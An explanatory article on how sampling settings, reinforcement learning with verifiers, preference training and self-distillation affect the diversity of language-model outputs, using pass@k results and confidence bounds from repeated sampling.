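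Many tools also use top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total and discards the rest. The software usually applies temperature first. If a policy splits 88/12 between A and B, a temperature of 0.6 raises A's probability to 96.5%. A top-p of 0.95 then removes B, so the policy always outputs A.

Temperature acts on one token at a time, so lowering it doesn't always favour the most common final answer. Suppose a model starts its reasoning in one of three ways. The first has a probability of 40% and always leads to A, while the other two have 30% each and always lead to B. At temperature 1 the model answers B 60% of the time, but at temperature 0 it always starts the first way and answers A.

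### Many texts, one answer

The variety of a model's tokens can be a poor guide to the variety of its answers. A model can vary its wording a great deal and still always give the same answer. If a 1,000-token response involves only one uncertain choice, between two equally likely tokens, its average entropy is only 0.0007 nats per token, but the answers split 50/50 if that choice decides the answer.

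Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a GRPO-trained version of it on 120 AIME problems. Among 16 responses to the same problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings (the first 300 characters), and the trained model produced 3.2. The average number of different final answers fell much less, from 9.4 to 8.0. Each problem has only one right answer, so nearly all of these different answers were wrong.

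*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), which counted valid solutions to problems that have many, also found that openings narrowed. During GRPO training, the entropy of the valid solutions' openings fell from 1.585 to 0.760, equivalent to going from 4.9 equally common openings to 2.1. The narrowing persisted across temperatures, top-p settings and length limits. At step 275, the model could still solve 64% of the problems it had solved at step 50, but it produced only 31% of the individual solutions it had found earlier. Some of the missing solutions may be rare ones that a second round of sampling would have missed even without more training.

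Drawing more samples doesn't always reveal more variety. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) increased the number of responses per problem from 8 to 64. The trained models' extra responses included almost no new types of solution in one domain and a few in Python programming.

### What pass@k measures

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, is the usual measure of what a model can still reach. Testers draw n samples, count the c right ones and calculate

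pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no right answer. If one of 256 samples is right, for example, pass@64 is 25%.

On a single problem, pass@k always rises with pass@1, as *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes. If a model keeps only one of its correct methods but is right just as often, its pass@k doesn't change. Training can lower pass@k only by making correct answers less likely on some problems.

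The average over many problems can behave differently. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while a trained model has a 90% chance on 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 54% and the base model 5%. With 18 attempts, both score about 60%. With 64, the base model reaches 96% and the trained model stays at 60%.

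### Base models ahead at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The models trained with verifiers did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually moved ahead when the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

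The researchers also followed one GRPO run on 2,000 mathematics problems. The table gives its scores in percent.

| Training step | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the improvement on the test problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 barely changed. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the test problems, and test pass@256 fell by 4.4. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from overfitting to a small training set.

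Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, especially on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A set of 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The programming results also support the finding, because a random guess almost never passes a full set of unit tests.

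Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, but its pass@k improved only slightly and stayed below the base model's. Adding a KL penalty of weight 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

### Whether reward training adds solutions

Yue and colleagues conclude that reward training concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already produce. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that training on solvable sub-tasks lets a model build complex solutions that were absent before.

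The disagreement depends partly on how rare a solution can be and still count as one the model already had. If a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each step right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. Raising the success rate on each step to 90% raises the overall rate to 35%. With 256 attempts, the base model would have only a 22% chance of solving the problem at least once, so most tests would count the problem as newly solvable, even though the base model could already get each step right half the time.

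The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that standard training can't produce outputs that had zero probability at the start. A softmax gives every text some probability, so in practice the limit is that training can't reward a solution the model never samples. The survey also reports that a long training run called ProRL kept expanding what a model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems, while progress on other tasks leveled off.

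Newer comparisons mostly find concentration, with exceptions:

- In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, the most common result was a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024, especially in mathematics. Coverage could grow where the base model rarely succeeded. On one programming benchmark, training a Qwen3 model on mathematics alone and training it on mathematics and code moved coverage in opposite directions.
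- Zhang and colleagues found a tie at k = 256, with 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the trained one, although training had nearly doubled pass@1.
- *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) could often reproduce a trained model's pass@k curve by searching over the base model's outputs with different sampling policies and budgets.
- In a small test in Verma's *What Broke & Why*, a trained 14-billion-parameter model led by 2.1 points at pass@1, but its base model led at pass@64.

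Some apparent gains are unrelated to reasoning. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) attributes most of the improvement to finishing within the length limit and solving familiar problems more reliably, and finds that training rarely lets models solve problems they couldn't solve before. Language models read the responses to 40 problems that the trained models solved more reliably, and classified 12 of the improvements as due to the form of the answer or how the grader treated it.

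Counts of gained and lost problems also need a baseline. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that GRPO lost 6.3% of problems that the base model could solve and gained 5.4% that it couldn't. Even without training, some problems would be solved in one round of sampling but not in another. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is a 46% chance that exactly one of two sets of 100 attempts will include a solution. Sampling the base model twice would show how much of the gains and losses comes from chance.

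### Why some problems become harder

The exact policy gradient for a single prompt raises the probability of a right answer, so lost problems need another explanation. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, point to interference through shared weights. To a first approximation, training on response y to problem x changes the log-probability of response y′ to another problem x′ by

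η × K × A(x, y)

where η is the step size, A is the advantage and K measures how similar the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities are. If K is negative, rewarding a solution to one problem makes the other solution less likely.

During their GRPO training, the log-probability of the base model's correct responses fell steadily, and pass@256 dropped below the base model's after about 300 steps. Across pairs of checkpoints, stronger interference was associated with larger losses in pass@128. This association supports their account, but the falling log-probabilities alone don't, because the trained model may simply word its solutions differently. Their remedy, training only on problems with low success rates and adding a forward KL term, improved coverage in their tests.

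Problems that the model never solves remain out of reach. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* with three rounds of training. In each round, the model imitated a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of its ability, then continued with GRPO. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. The teacher supplied new solutions, so the result doesn't show that rewards alone can produce them. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained to imitate a stronger one had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tested.

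Accuracy can improve without this much loss of variety. Zhang and colleagues generated text from their base model but used the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This mixture kept most of the accuracy gain, with 19.0% at pass@1, and reached 67.5% at pass@256, about six points above either model, though only the lead over the trained model was statistically clear. Choosing one model at random for each whole response reached only 61.5%. The token-level mixture runs both models at every step, so it needs more compute per attempt.

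### Open-ended writing

Requests for stories, jokes or advice have no verifier, so researchers compare the replies with one another. Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback gave less diverse outputs than models trained only by supervised fine-tuning. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that, on open-ended requests, each model tended to repeat itself and different models gave closely similar replies. Switching to another model may therefore add less variety than a user would expect.

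Reward training isn't the only cause of lost diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of a model through their training stages. Think, the version built for long reasoning, lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning, and the Instruct version lost most during DPO. RL-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, kept an average of 93% of the base model's diversity across 15 tasks.

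Reinforcement learning made Think's outputs more varied on most tasks, especially programming and summarization, but on GSM8K it reduced the Instruct version's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. Most of the decline in diversity came before reinforcement learning, as it did in the earlier tests of randomness.

Supervised fine-tuning narrows a model when the example answers are themselves narrow. Preference training has a further source of narrowing if raters favour familiar text. Suppose their judgments add α ln π_ref(y) to the reward, so that text the reference model finds likely scores higher. The best policy under a KL penalty of weight β is then proportional to

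π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp[r̄(y)/β]

where r̄(y) is now the part of the reward that reflects quality. If two equally good story openings start at odds of 2 to 1, the usual target keeps those odds. With α equal to β, they become 4 to 1, as if someone had halved the temperature for whole responses. With α five times as large as β, they become 64 to 1. A slight preference for familiar text can therefore remove most of the variety when the penalty is small.

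*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) attributes much of the loss to this preference, which it calls typicality bias, and proposes a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for several answers in one reply, with a probability for each, and then picks from the list. This fits the finding that models describe distributions much better than they sample from them. The method moves the variety from between replies to within one reply, so users who always take the first item may still get the same answer.

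### Self-distillation

Self-distillation, a newer training method, can narrow outputs further. The model writes several responses to a question, and the software picks a correct one as a demonstration and gives it to a copy of the model, the teacher. The original model then learns to imitate the teacher's token probabilities on the original's own responses. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) compared this method with GRPO on science questions. Scores are in percent.

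| Model | GRPO, pass@1 | Self-distillation, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@16 | Self-distillation, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.9 | 72.7 | 83.6 | 78.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 62.0 | 69.1 | 84.0 | 75.5 |

Common solutions serve as demonstrations more often, and the teacher then favours responses that resemble them. With a KL penalty of weight β, Nicolicioiu and colleagues show that if one right answer starts out k times as likely as another, the best self-distilled policy has a ratio of

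k × exp[d/(1 + β)]

where d is how much more the demonstrations raise the first answer's log-probability than the second's, on average. If k is 2, d is 1 and β is close to zero, the ratio grows to 5.4. Under an ordinary KL-penalized reward, it would stay at 2.

The questions were multiple-choice, which makes the pass@16 gap hard to interpret. With four options, random guessing would reach a pass@16 of 99%, so a model can score well by varying its answers. The researchers' other task, finding a path through a graph with several valid routes, avoids this problem. The self-distilled models used the fewest kinds of route and failed on harder graphs that required less common ones. Supplying more varied demonstrations from other models didn't fix this.

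On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO models but lower pass@16, so ranking the methods by entropy would have put them in the wrong order.

### What repeated sampling can establish

Suppose someone asks a model the same question 40 times, in separate conversations with the same settings, and gets A every time. If the model had a probability q of giving some other answer, the chance of seeing 40 As in a row would be (1 − q)^40. This drops to 5% when

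q = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 7.2%

So 40 identical replies still allow a second answer at up to about 7%, with 95% confidence.

| Identical replies | Highest plausible chance of a different answer (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of replies gives nearly the same bound.

In the guessing task, 40 replies that are all A are enough to rule out exact probability matching, since a matcher would output that sequence only about once in 750 million tries. The same result doesn't distinguish a policy that always outputs A from one that outputs A 95% of the time. If 24 of the 40 replies are A, the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 75%, which includes an even split. Narrowing the interval to three points either side of 60% takes about 1,000 replies.

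The bound applies only to the prompt, model version and settings tested. Forty identical replies at temperature zero give no information about the spread at temperature 1, because greedy decoding would produce identical replies from almost any policy. If the replies came at temperature 0.5 and the answer is a single token, the 7.2% bound corresponds to about 22% at temperature 1. The bound is also too low if someone tries many prompts and reports only the one that gave identical replies.

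Benchmark scores vary for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues evaluated the same trained model six times on the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, and its pass@1 ranged from 20.4% to 23.3%. They did not count differences of about 1.5 points between separate runs as improvements. With one attempt per problem and an accuracy near 20%, sampling alone could give the score a standard deviation of up to 7 points.

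A reply is one draw from the policy and reveals little about the other replies the policy could produce, as the first row of the table shows. A useful report gives the count of each answer, such as 24 As in 40 replies, along with the exact prompt, model version, temperature and top-p setting. It should also state whether the model reasoned before answering and whether the replies came from one trained model or several, because models from separate training runs can favor different answers.
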